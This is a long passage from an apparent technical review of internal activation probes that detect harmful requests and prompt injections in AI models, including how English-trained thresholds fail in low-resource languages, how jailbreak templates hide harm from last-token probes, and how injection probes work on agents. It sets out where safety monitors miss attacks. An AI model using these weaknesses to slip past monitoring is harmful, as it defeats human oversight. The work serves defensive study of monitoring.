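The main tests of LASA and consistency training measure unsafe answers and general ability. They don't include harmless requests worded like harmful ones, so a model that refuses too often could still score well. Consistency training changes the activations that an internal monitor reads, so a developer would have to retrain any existing monitor. Bu and colleagues don't test whether a monitor trained only on English would work better in Swahili after this training.

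## Internal monitors trained on English: scores that shift between languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, its activations often still carry a signal that the request is harmful. Monitors trained on English or other high-resource languages can detect much of this signal, and they usually score harmful requests above harmless ones even in languages where the model seldom refuses. But the scores tend to be lower than in English, so a threshold set on English data can miss many harmful requests. A few labeled examples in the new language often restore much of the lost detection.

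### Two ways to miss half the harmful requests

Suppose a monitor's scores for English requests follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones average 0. A threshold of 2 then catches about 98% of harmful requests and flags about 2% of harmless ones. The table adds two invented languages in which harmful requests average only 2.

| | Harmful average | Harmless average | AUROC | Caught at a threshold of 2 | With the threshold midway between the averages |
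|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 98% | 98% caught, 2% false alarms |
| Shifted: all scores fall by 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.998 | 50% | 98% caught, 2% false alarms |
| Narrowed: only harmful scores fall | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 50% | 84% caught, 16% false alarms |

The English threshold catches half of the harmful requests in each language. Lowering it to 0 fixes this in the language whose scores shifted, but lowering it to 1 in the language whose scores narrowed causes many false alarms.

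A developer may need very few examples to find the new threshold. If they score one harmful and one harmless request in the shifted language and set the threshold midway between the two scores, it will typically be off by about 0.7. A threshold 0.7 too high still catches 90% of harmful requests, and one 0.7 too low flags 10% of harmless ones. With 32 requests of each kind, the typical error falls to about 0.13.

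### Low scores that still rank well

Aziz and colleagues extended the PolyRefuse prompts to 23 languages and tested three open models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

| | Ten high-resource languages | Seven medium-resource languages | Six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
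| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The low-resource languages were Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in these languages, so in most cases they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently. Yoruba was an exception on Qwen, which refused 44% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human raters on 92.5% of a sample of low-resource answers. It mostly erred by counting answers as refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower.

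To test whether the models represented the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages, using a difference of means at the last token. A request's score is the component of its activations along this direction. For each model, they used the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most. Removing it there cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

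The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests in the remaining languages. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most and far above chance in all, including several where the model rarely refused. This result doesn't depend on the judge, because the labels come from the datasets.

In all three models, however, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages. The drop was clearest for harmful requests, so real languages probably combine a shift with some narrowing. Adding the direction to the activations made Qwen refuse more in low-resource languages, but reaching the highest refusal rate took a larger amount than in high-resource ones, as expected if these requests start further from the range that triggers refusal. Qwen did not refuse some of them no matter how much the team added.

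The paper's title calls these "action failures, not representation failures", but the paper concludes only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. Even that conclusion needs qualification, because the direction may partly measure how close the model is to refusing. The team chose the layer by its effect on refusal and read the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. The harmless requests were also everyday instructions from Alpaca, which are easy to tell from requests for weapons or malware. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) challenges the high AUROCs for this reason.

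Oppong and colleagues also applied an English probe to other languages, but they treat lower confidence as a sign that a language has its own separate representation of harm. This is weak evidence, because a shift in scores also lowers confidence. They centered the activations by subtracting an average before fitting the probe, but this removes a shift between languages only if each language has its own average subtracted.

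Thresholds can also fail to transfer between languages on a larger model and for a different purpose. Yoo and colleagues examined activation capping, which keeps a model close to its usual assistant persona by raising any activation that falls below a floor along one direction in activation space. The floor is the 25th percentile of values from a set of calibration conversations. On Qwen3-32B, they compared each language's average position with the English floor and found that floors set in English don't transfer. Where a language's average lies below the floor, the cap would alter ordinary answers that need no correction.

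### Resetting the threshold with a few local examples

The simplest repair Aziz and colleagues tested keeps the high-resource direction and changes only the threshold. For each language, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a few labeled requests. The high-resource threshold was often badly placed, especially for Qwen and Llama, and resetting it with one or two harmful and harmless examples often improved F1 on new requests. Computing a new direction from the same few examples, which means estimating thousands of numbers instead of one, usually worked less well.

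They also built a slightly richer detector, the low-rank classifier:

1. They compute a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages.
2. They find ten perpendicular directions that cover the same space. Projecting a request's activations onto these turns thousands of numbers into ten.
3. They fit a linear probe to the ten numbers, using the high-resource examples and any local ones.
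4. They choose a threshold and then freeze everything before testing.

A single direction keeps only what the ten languages have most in common, while the low-rank classifier can also use differences in how harm appears in, say, Japanese and Spanish. Averaged over the three models and different numbers of local examples, F1 rose slightly, from 0.78 with one direction to 0.81 with ten.

A developer may not need examples in every language. When Aziz and colleagues added examples from one low-resource language and tested on another, Gemma's average F1 was 0.91, the same as when it was tested on the language of the added examples. Qwen's fell from 0.84 to 0.79 and Llama's from 0.80 to 0.63. Neither script nor language family explained which pairs worked well.

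The classifiers also worked on prompts from other sources. On MultiJail, which native speakers translated, the best Gemma classifier reached 93% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless ones passed). Native speakers also wrote or edited IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages that includes local harms such as religious and ethnic tensions. Gemma's best classifier reached 90% there. Llama's best results were 77% on MultiJail and 71% on IndoSafety. The harmless requests still came from PolyRefuse or from translations of its English ones, so only the harmful requests made these tests demanding. On IndoSafety, the classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where the wording is less openly dangerous than in a request about weapons.

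### From detecting harm to refusing it

Aziz and colleagues then used the classifier to control refusal. The system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations at one layer if the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes the direction if it labels the request harmless. They measured success by selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

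The table compares their method with CAST, an earlier method that also changes the activations only when a score crosses a threshold. Both methods had the same data, including 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The figures are averages over the six low-resource languages.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
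| CAST, with local examples | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| Low-rank classifier, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Low-rank classifier, with local examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The method gained 20 points over the unmodified models, which is a fairer measure of progress than its gain over CAST, the best of the adapted baselines, because CAST did no better overall than the unmodified models. Almost all of the 20-point gain came from refusing more harmful requests, 67.2% instead of 43.9%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 9.9% to 12.7%. The method added at most about 2% to response time and barely changed scores on a general knowledge test.

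Qwen and Gemma got most of the benefit without any local examples, but Llama was less selective than its unmodified version until the team added some. A developer who assumed Llama would behave like the other two would have made it worse in the languages where it most needed improvement, so developers need to test each model separately.

The models still answered about a third of the harmful requests, but for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had labeled 94% of these requests harmless. In Qwen, it had labeled 68% of them harmful, but adding the direction didn't produce a refusal. In Amharic, the extreme case, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, yet Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful requests after the system had added the direction.

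This suggests that the classifier would be more effective as an ordinary monitor that blocks what it flags. Across the six languages, it flagged 85% of harmful requests on Qwen, but the model refused only 63%. On Llama it flagged 68% and the model refused 48%, while on Gemma both rates were 91%. But blocking would also stop every harmless request that the classifier flags by mistake, whereas a model can still answer such a request after the direction is added.

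### Reading the layer where languages align best

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tried to reduce the differences between languages before training a detector, by choosing a layer where translations have similar activations. They scored each layer of Llama 3.3 70B with a "universality score":

U = (average similarity of translation pairs) − (average similarity of unrelated pairs)

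Wu and colleagues had used nearly the same measure, but with the last token's activations instead of an average over all tokens. The score was highest at layer 57 of 81, about 70% of the way through the model.

They then trained a small neural network on that layer's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts. For training, they used 2,800 English examples and their translations into 28 other languages. They also included eight ciphers, which are simple encodings of English such as shifting every letter along the alphabet. OmniGuard therefore does not test training on English alone. The table shows the accuracy of OmniGuard and two text guards, in percent.

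| | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.2 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
| OmniGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 | 73.1 |

OmniGuard's score dropped by less than three points between the two groups of languages, compared with 15 for PolyGuard. But OmniGuard's overall average implies that about 40 of the 53 natural languages were in the low-resource group, which must therefore include many with plenty of text online. The small drop is thus weaker evidence about languages such as Amharic or Zulu than the label "low-resource" implies. On languages and ciphers left out of training, OmniGuard averaged 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard that Verma and colleagues fine-tuned on the same training languages.

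Most of the benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, which favors a detector that flags too often. On the four that also contain harmless texts, OmniGuard's accuracy was only 69% to 77%, slightly below PolyGuard's. Its apparent lead may therefore come partly from flagging more often. Accuracy at one fixed cutoff also does not show whether the scores shift between languages.

Accuracy on those four benchmarks varied by layer, averaging 73% at layer 57, 64% at layer 10, 68% at layer 75 and 59% at the last layer. Verma and colleagues didn't compare layer 57 with other layers near the middle, so it is unclear whether choosing a layer by universality score works better than picking any layer near the middle. Aziz and colleagues instead chose layers by their effect on refusal. Their classifiers were much smaller than OmniGuard's type but did as well or better when both were trained on the same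 data, particularly on Qwen.

OmniGuard also classified a set of prompts in 0.04 seconds, while DuoGuard, the fastest text guard in the comparison, took 4.85 seconds on the same set.

### High-stakes conversations in Indonesian

Wiryadi (2026) tests transfer to a new language more cleanly. McKenzie and colleagues had trained linear probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful requests. Wiryadi translated the evaluation data into Indonesian, which was not in the training data, and ran the probes without retraining them. The mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B.

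A loss of about 0.01 is small compared with the 6–13% that the probes lost on realistic conversations after training on artificial ones. Wiryadi concludes that the gap between artificial and realistic data is the more pressing concern for deployment. That seems right for Indonesian, but Indonesian is a favorable case because it uses the Latin alphabet and has enough text online for Yoo and colleagues to class it as high-resource. The AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold set on English data would still work.

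Wiryadi also looked for what the misclassified conversations had in common by breaking the activations into features that researchers can try to interpret. On Llama, some features loosely related to technical infrastructure and finance were 10–15% more common in errors than in correct classifications. On Gemma, the analysis produced nothing useful.

### How Anthropic and Google set their thresholds

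Two papers from January 2026 describe monitors built for widely used chatbots, and neither reports results by language. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate text classifier examines the exchange too, and the final score combines both:

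z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In a trial on real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The overall flag rate is weak evidence about any one language. If scores in one language were unusually low, the system would raise few false alarms in it, which would look like good performance unless someone also measured missed attacks.

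In their experiments on individual classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. A threshold this strict makes a shift in scores more damaging. With the invented scores from the start of this section, a 0.1% false-alarm rate in English requires a threshold of about 3.1, which catches 82% of harmful requests in English but only 14% in the shifted language.

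A two-stage system reduces this effect because its first threshold can be much lower. If the hypothetical monitor sent 5.5% of harmless English requests to the text classifier, its threshold would be about 1.6. It would then send 99% of harmful requests in English and 66% in the shifted language, so the other third would never reach the classifier. For the requests that did, the low probe score would still make up more than half of the final score.

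Kramár and colleagues at Google use weighted validation error to set a single threshold for each probe. They tested the Gemini probes on long documents, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks and automated attacks, but did not test how the probes perform when the language changes.

Their results on long documents show that a fixed threshold can fail badly when the input changes. A probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in long documents. A probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones. Adding long documents to the training data for an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reduced its missed long attacks from 88% to 1%, but training took 22 times as much compute. Adding short translated prompts should take far less, since most of that compute went to handling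 very long inputs.

The two companies' probes also differ in ways that could affect transfer between languages. Google's reads one layer halfway through the model, around where models tend to represent different languages most similarly. Anthropic's reads every layer, which worked best in its jailbreak tests but includes the early and late layers, where languages differ most. Both probes smooth scores over short runs of tokens. Google's selected probe uses ten-token windows. If its tokenizer splits text at the same rates as GPT-5's, each window would hold about eight English words but only five Swahili words, and so would cover less of a Swahili request.

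Developers could measure much of this with existing methods. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. It applies English-trained probes to nine other languages and compares them with probes trained on the target language or on several languages together. It measures ranking separately from calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual success rates. The same design would show whether a safety monitor had lost information in a language or only needed a new threshold.

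A developer can correct a pure shift without collecting any attacks. Ordinary traffic is almost all harmless, so the developer can use it to set each language's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. In the shifted language above, a target of 0.1% would move the threshold from 3.1 to 1.1 and raise the catch rate from 14% back to 82%. In the narrowed language, harmless requests score just as they do in English, so the threshold would stay at 3.1. The monitor would still miss 86% of harmful requests, and the developer would need harmful examples in that language to discover this.

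## Internal monitors trained on English: harmless requests that look harmful

English-trained monitors have high AUROCs in other languages when they must separate harmful requests from everyday instructions. The AUROCs fall when the harmless requests share the topics and wording of harmful ones. They also fall in English, but one study found a much larger drop in Swahili, Telugu and Amharic. Changing the threshold can't fix a drop in AUROC. It is less clear whether the models fail to represent the harm in those languages or the monitors fail to detect it.

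### What a probe can learn from easy examples

Many studies of probes take harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca. Harmless examples like Alpaca's are easy negatives because they also differ from the harmful requests in topic, vocabulary and length, so a probe can tell the two apart without relying on harmfulness.

Suppose an English-trained probe adds 1 point for harm and 2 points for alarming topics or words. Suppose also that in another language, the model represents harm only a fifth as strongly as in English, but alarming topics just as strongly. The scores below are invented averages, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

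| | Harmful | Harmless but alarming | Everyday | AUROC against everyday requests | AUROC against alarming ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Another language | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.61 |

The harm signal is 80% weaker in the second language, yet the probe still ranks harmful requests above everyday ones almost perfectly. Only comparing harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful shows the loss.

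Hard negatives remove some of these shortcuts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe English prompts with alarming words for *XSTest*, including homonyms, figures of speech and questions about historical events. They made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that real probes do rely on wording. The probes were usually over 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections they were trained on, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%. The team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When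 GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the rewrites correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

### Matched requests in English

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether a probe can separate harmful requests from legitimate work on the same subject. For each of five models, Schwarz trained a probe on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and set a threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests. The main test used 70 pairs of requests, each pair sharing a topic. A typical pair might contrast a request for help deploying malware with one for help analyzing it during an authorized investigation.

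| | AUROC, AdvBench against safe XSTest prompts | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

The last three columns refer to the matched pairs. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless match in 83% to 93% of pairs, but the topic also affected both scores. For example, if a malware pair scores 9 and 8 and a fraud pair scores 7 and 6, no single threshold can separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%. Other kinds of probe trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca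 prompts blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests, but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

New probes trained on matched pairs could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look harmful, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the three models tested. Some of that success may come from leftover clues in the wording, since classifiers that counted words or character sequences reached about 0.95 with the same training. Language models wrote the pairs, and no second person checked Schwarz's labels. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but rated only 72% of the pairs as similarly phrased.

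A classifier with a fairly high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts when false alarms are kept low. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that catches only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Training on hard negatives

One remedy is to train the probe on harmless requests that look harmful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest using four base models, which had not yet had chatbot training, and tested them on types of prompt left out of the probes' training data. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

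The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a different collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of everyday Alpaca instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. Scores can therefore shift greatly between two collections in the same language.

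Tsatsos mainly wanted to know whether a developer can reuse a probe after further training changes the model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° in the models' chat and reasoning versions, but the original probes' AUROCs on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. If rotation by θ were the only change, a probe would keep cos θ of the gap between safe and unsafe prompts, or 87% at 30°. A moderate angle between two languages' harm directions is therefore a poor reason to expect a monitor to fail.

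### Evidence that fades before the last token

A probe can also miss harmful requests because it reads the wrong token position. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last token of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts in English. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests. When Doda embedded the same requests in jailbreak templates, the probes caught 72% on Llama 3.1 8B, 87% on Mistral 7B and 64% on OLMo 3 7B. They also flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest's safe prompts, so lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would have flagged even more safe prompts.

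Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens of the missed jailbreaks. In all 279 cases where the original request could be located within the template, the probe detected it at the request's tokens but not at the last token. On Llama, the probe's average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.998 at the request to 0.174 at the last token.

Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt doesn't solve this, because that flagged every jailbreak and also every safe XSTest prompt. Doda got better results by looking at the whole sequence of activations. The method fits one statistical model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, then compares how well each explains a new prompt:

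s = (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / T

Here each p is the probability density that one of the models assigns to the sequence, and T is the number of tokens. A high s means the sequence looks more like those of harmful prompts. This score caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the safe XSTest prompts. Doda presents it as a way to diagnose the failure rather than a finished monitor, and did not test other languages.

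### Hard negatives in ten languages

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, by Balani and Panda, extends the comparison beyond English. They made an easy test from AdvBench and Alpaca, and a hard one from XSTest, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 on the easy test and 0.53 on the hard one. They translated the prompts into nine languages, trained a linear probe for each test on English activations, and applied it to the translations. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, along with chrF, a measure of translation quality.

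| | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 100.0 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 76.6 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 62.4 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | mid | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
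| Hindi | mid | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

On Qwen, the probe's average drop in score from the easy test to the hard test was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. On Aya, the drops were 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251. The 95% interval for Amharic on Qwen runs from 0.50 to 0.60, so the probe may have done no better than chance there. It did clearly better than chance in Swahili and Telugu.

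Two models from different developers give such similar results that a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation. But both tests used the same translations, so a translation problem would affect both models.

### Translation quality and tokenizer fertility

Balani and Panda used one small, 600-million-parameter translation model. To check its translations, they had it translate the hard prompts back into English and compared the results with the originals using chrF, a score based on short runs of characters. Precision is the share of runs in the back-translation that also occur in the original, and recall is the share of the original's runs that reappear. chrF combines the two, as F1 does, and identical texts score 100.

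Languages with lower chrF tended to lose more AUROC on Qwen, with a correlation of −0.75. Without Amharic, the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all have a chrF of about 68, but their AUROCs on Qwen fell by very different amounts (0.208, 0.039 and 0.019).

After controlling for chrF, resource tier still correlated with the loss, at 0.70 on Qwen and 0.71 on Aya. The researchers report p-values of 0.038 and 0.032, but these match a calculation that doesn't count chrF as a control. Counting it gives about 0.06 and 0.05, which is borderline evidence from nine languages.

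A high chrF doesn't guarantee a good translation. A word-for-word version of "kill time" could sound violent in Telugu and still be translated back into English unchanged. A good translation may replace an English homonym with a word that has no harmful meaning, which turns a hard negative into an easy one. Homonyms and figures of speech make up 50 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

For bad translation to explain the whole drop, about a quarter of the Swahili and Telugu prompts and about two thirds of the Amharic ones would have to be garbled. This rough estimate assumes that garbled prompts get random scores, that they are equally common among harmful and harmless prompts, and that the probe ranks all the others as well as it does in English. Translation errors could explain a good part of the loss, but probably not all of it. Oppong and colleagues also found that the English refusal signal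 was weak in Amharic and Swahili even when native speakers had corrected the prompts.

Tokenizer fertility may also explain the loss. Balani and Panda measured it as tokens per word of the English original, and on Qwen it ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. Its correlation with the loss was 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya, but only the Aya correlation was statistically significant. When they controlled for both chrF and fertility, the correlation between tier and loss fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither was significant.

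Fertility alone does not easily explain the Hindi result. On Qwen, Hindi needs slightly more tokens than Amharic (5.34 compared with 5.16), yet it lost only 0.069 while Amharic lost 0.416. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of resource tier, fertility and translation quality, because the low-resource languages in the study tend to do badly on all three.

### How hard the hard test was

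Balani and Panda describe XSTest's 200 harmful prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which would make all 450 prompts safe. In the original dataset, those 200 prompts are unsafe and the other 250 are safe. The numbers match, so Balani and Panda probably used the right labels but described them wrongly.

More important, their hard test changes the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones. Schwarz found that, in English, probes trained on AdvBench blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts at the same thresholds where they blocked most harmless requests in the matched pairs, so XSTest's safe prompts are not difficult for every probe. Part of the drop in Swahili may come from XSTest's unsafe prompts, which are single questions whose harm can depend on one word. A cleaner test would keep the AdvBench requests and replace only the Alpaca prompts.

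The probes also had an advantage they may not have in real use, because Balani and Panda tested them on translations of the same 450 English prompts they were trained on. Each prompt supplies thousands of activations, so a linear probe could fit almost any labeling of 450 prompts. If a French translation produces activations close to those of its English original, the probe may label it correctly without having learned anything general about harm. The test may therefore partly measure how closely translations match in general, and that match could be poor in Amharic for reasons unrelated to safety. Repeating the test with arbitrary labels would show how much of the result is specific to harm.

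The choice of layer and token may have made the low-resource results worse. On Qwen, the hard-test probe read layer 23 of 28 because that layer worked best in English, while the easy-test probe read layer 13, nearer the middle, where activations for different languages are usually more alike. A late layer can't be the whole explanation, because the hard-test probe on Aya read layer 20 of 32 and its performance fell nearly as much. Both probes read the last token after the chat formatting, where activations tend to reflect whether the model is about to refuse more than whether the request is harmful. In a language where the model seldom refuses, harm could be detectable at an earlier token but not at the last one.

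### Whether a new threshold would be enough

Aziz and colleagues conclude that models often keep some information about harm in low-resource languages. Balani and Panda's results are compatible with this, since an AUROC of 0.79 in Swahili is far above chance. But their results undermine the stronger claim that the signal is intact and only the threshold is wrong, which high AUROCs against Alpaca prompts can't support in any language.

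If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC also limits what any threshold can achieve. With Qwen's results on the hard test, a threshold midway between the two groups would give roughly these rates:

| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 3% |
| Hindi | 85% | 15% |
| Swahili | 71% | 29% |
| Amharic | 54% | 46% |

Resetting the threshold can still be worthwhile, because most requests are ordinary and a monitor can easily tell them from harmful ones. The false alarms would mainly affect people with good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects, such as a nurse asking in Swahili about overdoses.

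Balani and Panda go further and conclude that the representation of harm degrades in low-resource languages. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't train a probe in those languages. On the matched English pairs, Schwarz's original probes for three models scored only 0.70 to 0.81, but probes trained on such pairs scored at least 0.98. The first result alone might have suggested that these models barely represent the difference between the paired requests in English.

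The same experiment in Swahili would need hard negatives written by native speakers, with separate prompts for training and testing. If a Swahili-trained probe did much better than the English one, developers could improve the monitor by collecting Swahili examples. If it did no better, even at other layers and tokens, the model itself would probably need to represent harm in Swahili more clearly.

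## Internal detectors of prompt injection in a second language

An internal monitor for prompt injection looks for signs that an agent has just read an instruction planted by an outsider. In August 2026, Dong and colleagues reported that a probe trained on English conversations ranked injections in Chinese almost as well as those in English. No other published work appears to compare such a probe's AUROC in different languages. The result covers one model, which is strong in both languages. Part of the probe's success may come from cues that translation doesn't change, such as how far a conversation has progressed.

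### Exposure, compliance and harm

An agent summarizing a user's email is exposed to an injection as soon as its email tool returns a message with instructions to forward an invoice to a stranger. The agent complies only if it forwards the invoice. A detector of exposure should flag the message whether or not the agent complies, ideally before the agent acts.

Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user wanted. If a landlord's letter asks for a higher payment, the agent should ignore that instruction when the user wanted a summary, but not when the user told it to do what the letter says. The detector therefore needs information about how an instruction relates to the user's task, and the two may be in different languages. A monitor for harmful requests could miss the landlord's harmless-looking instruction and flag a news article about a bombing, which contains no instruction.

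Anthropic already uses such detectors, called injection probes, in many of its products to check the text that tools return to its models, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

### Comparing activations before and after a document

An early detector came from Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?* They read the model's last-token activations twice, once after the user's task alone and once after the task and the document together, and took the difference:

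Δ = h(task and document) − h(task)

A document that only supplies information should change the model's representation of its task less than one that adds a new instruction. A linear probe on Δ reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models tested. Although trained only on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, the probe also detected jailbreaks and malicious instructions. In a second version, a small network turned the two sets of activations into a single distance. The distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so this detector measured exposure to the injection more than compliance with it.

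Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran a small test of injections in other languages on Mixtral 8x7B. They translated 100 injected trivia questions into German, French, Italian, Spanish and Arabic, and left the user's task and the document in English.

| | Average distance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| English document, no injection | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| English injection | 1.35 | 0.17 |
| Translated injection | 1.20 | 0.24 |

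If the distances follow bell curves, a threshold of 0.95, midway between the two English averages, would catch about 99% of the English injections and 85% of the translated ones. It would flag about 2% of the clean documents.

The test had no clean documents with a harmless foreign-language passage, so part of the distance could come from the change of language itself. Subtraction should remove a constant language offset when the task and document are in the same language, but not when they are in different languages. The paper also gives only one average for all five languages. On a larger private test set of about 13,000 examples, which included multilingual documents and instructions, the probe's AUROC was 0.934, or 0.989 after retraining on similar data. The paper doesn't break these results down by language either.

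### Probing agents as they work

An agent may read a dozen emails and web pages before it encounters an injection. Dong and colleagues studied this situation using *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for banking, office work, messaging and travel, and some tools return malicious text. They ran eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The full design combined four applications, four sets of standing instructions and six styles of attack, which gave 92 usable settings and about 61,600 planned runs for most models.

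Each point where the agent is about to respond is one example. It is labeled positive if the latest tool result contains an injection and negative otherwise, regardless of what the agent does next. If the agent reads a poisoned email and then an ordinary calendar entry, the example after the email is positive and the one after the calendar entry is negative, even though the injection is still in the conversation.

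The probe reads activations just before the agent responds. On Qwen3-8B, the best AUROC was 0.976 at that point but fell to 0.794 after the model had written its command to a tool.

The team trained the probes on eight settings and tested them on 16 others in which the application, the attack style and the standing instructions were all new. The AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same test data to pick each model's best layer. The best layer varied widely between models, from the second of 32 in one to the second-to-last of 93 in another. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average AUROC over all layers was about 0.72, compared with 0.93 at the best layer. Qwen3-8B was much less sensitive to the choice of layer, with an average of 0.948.

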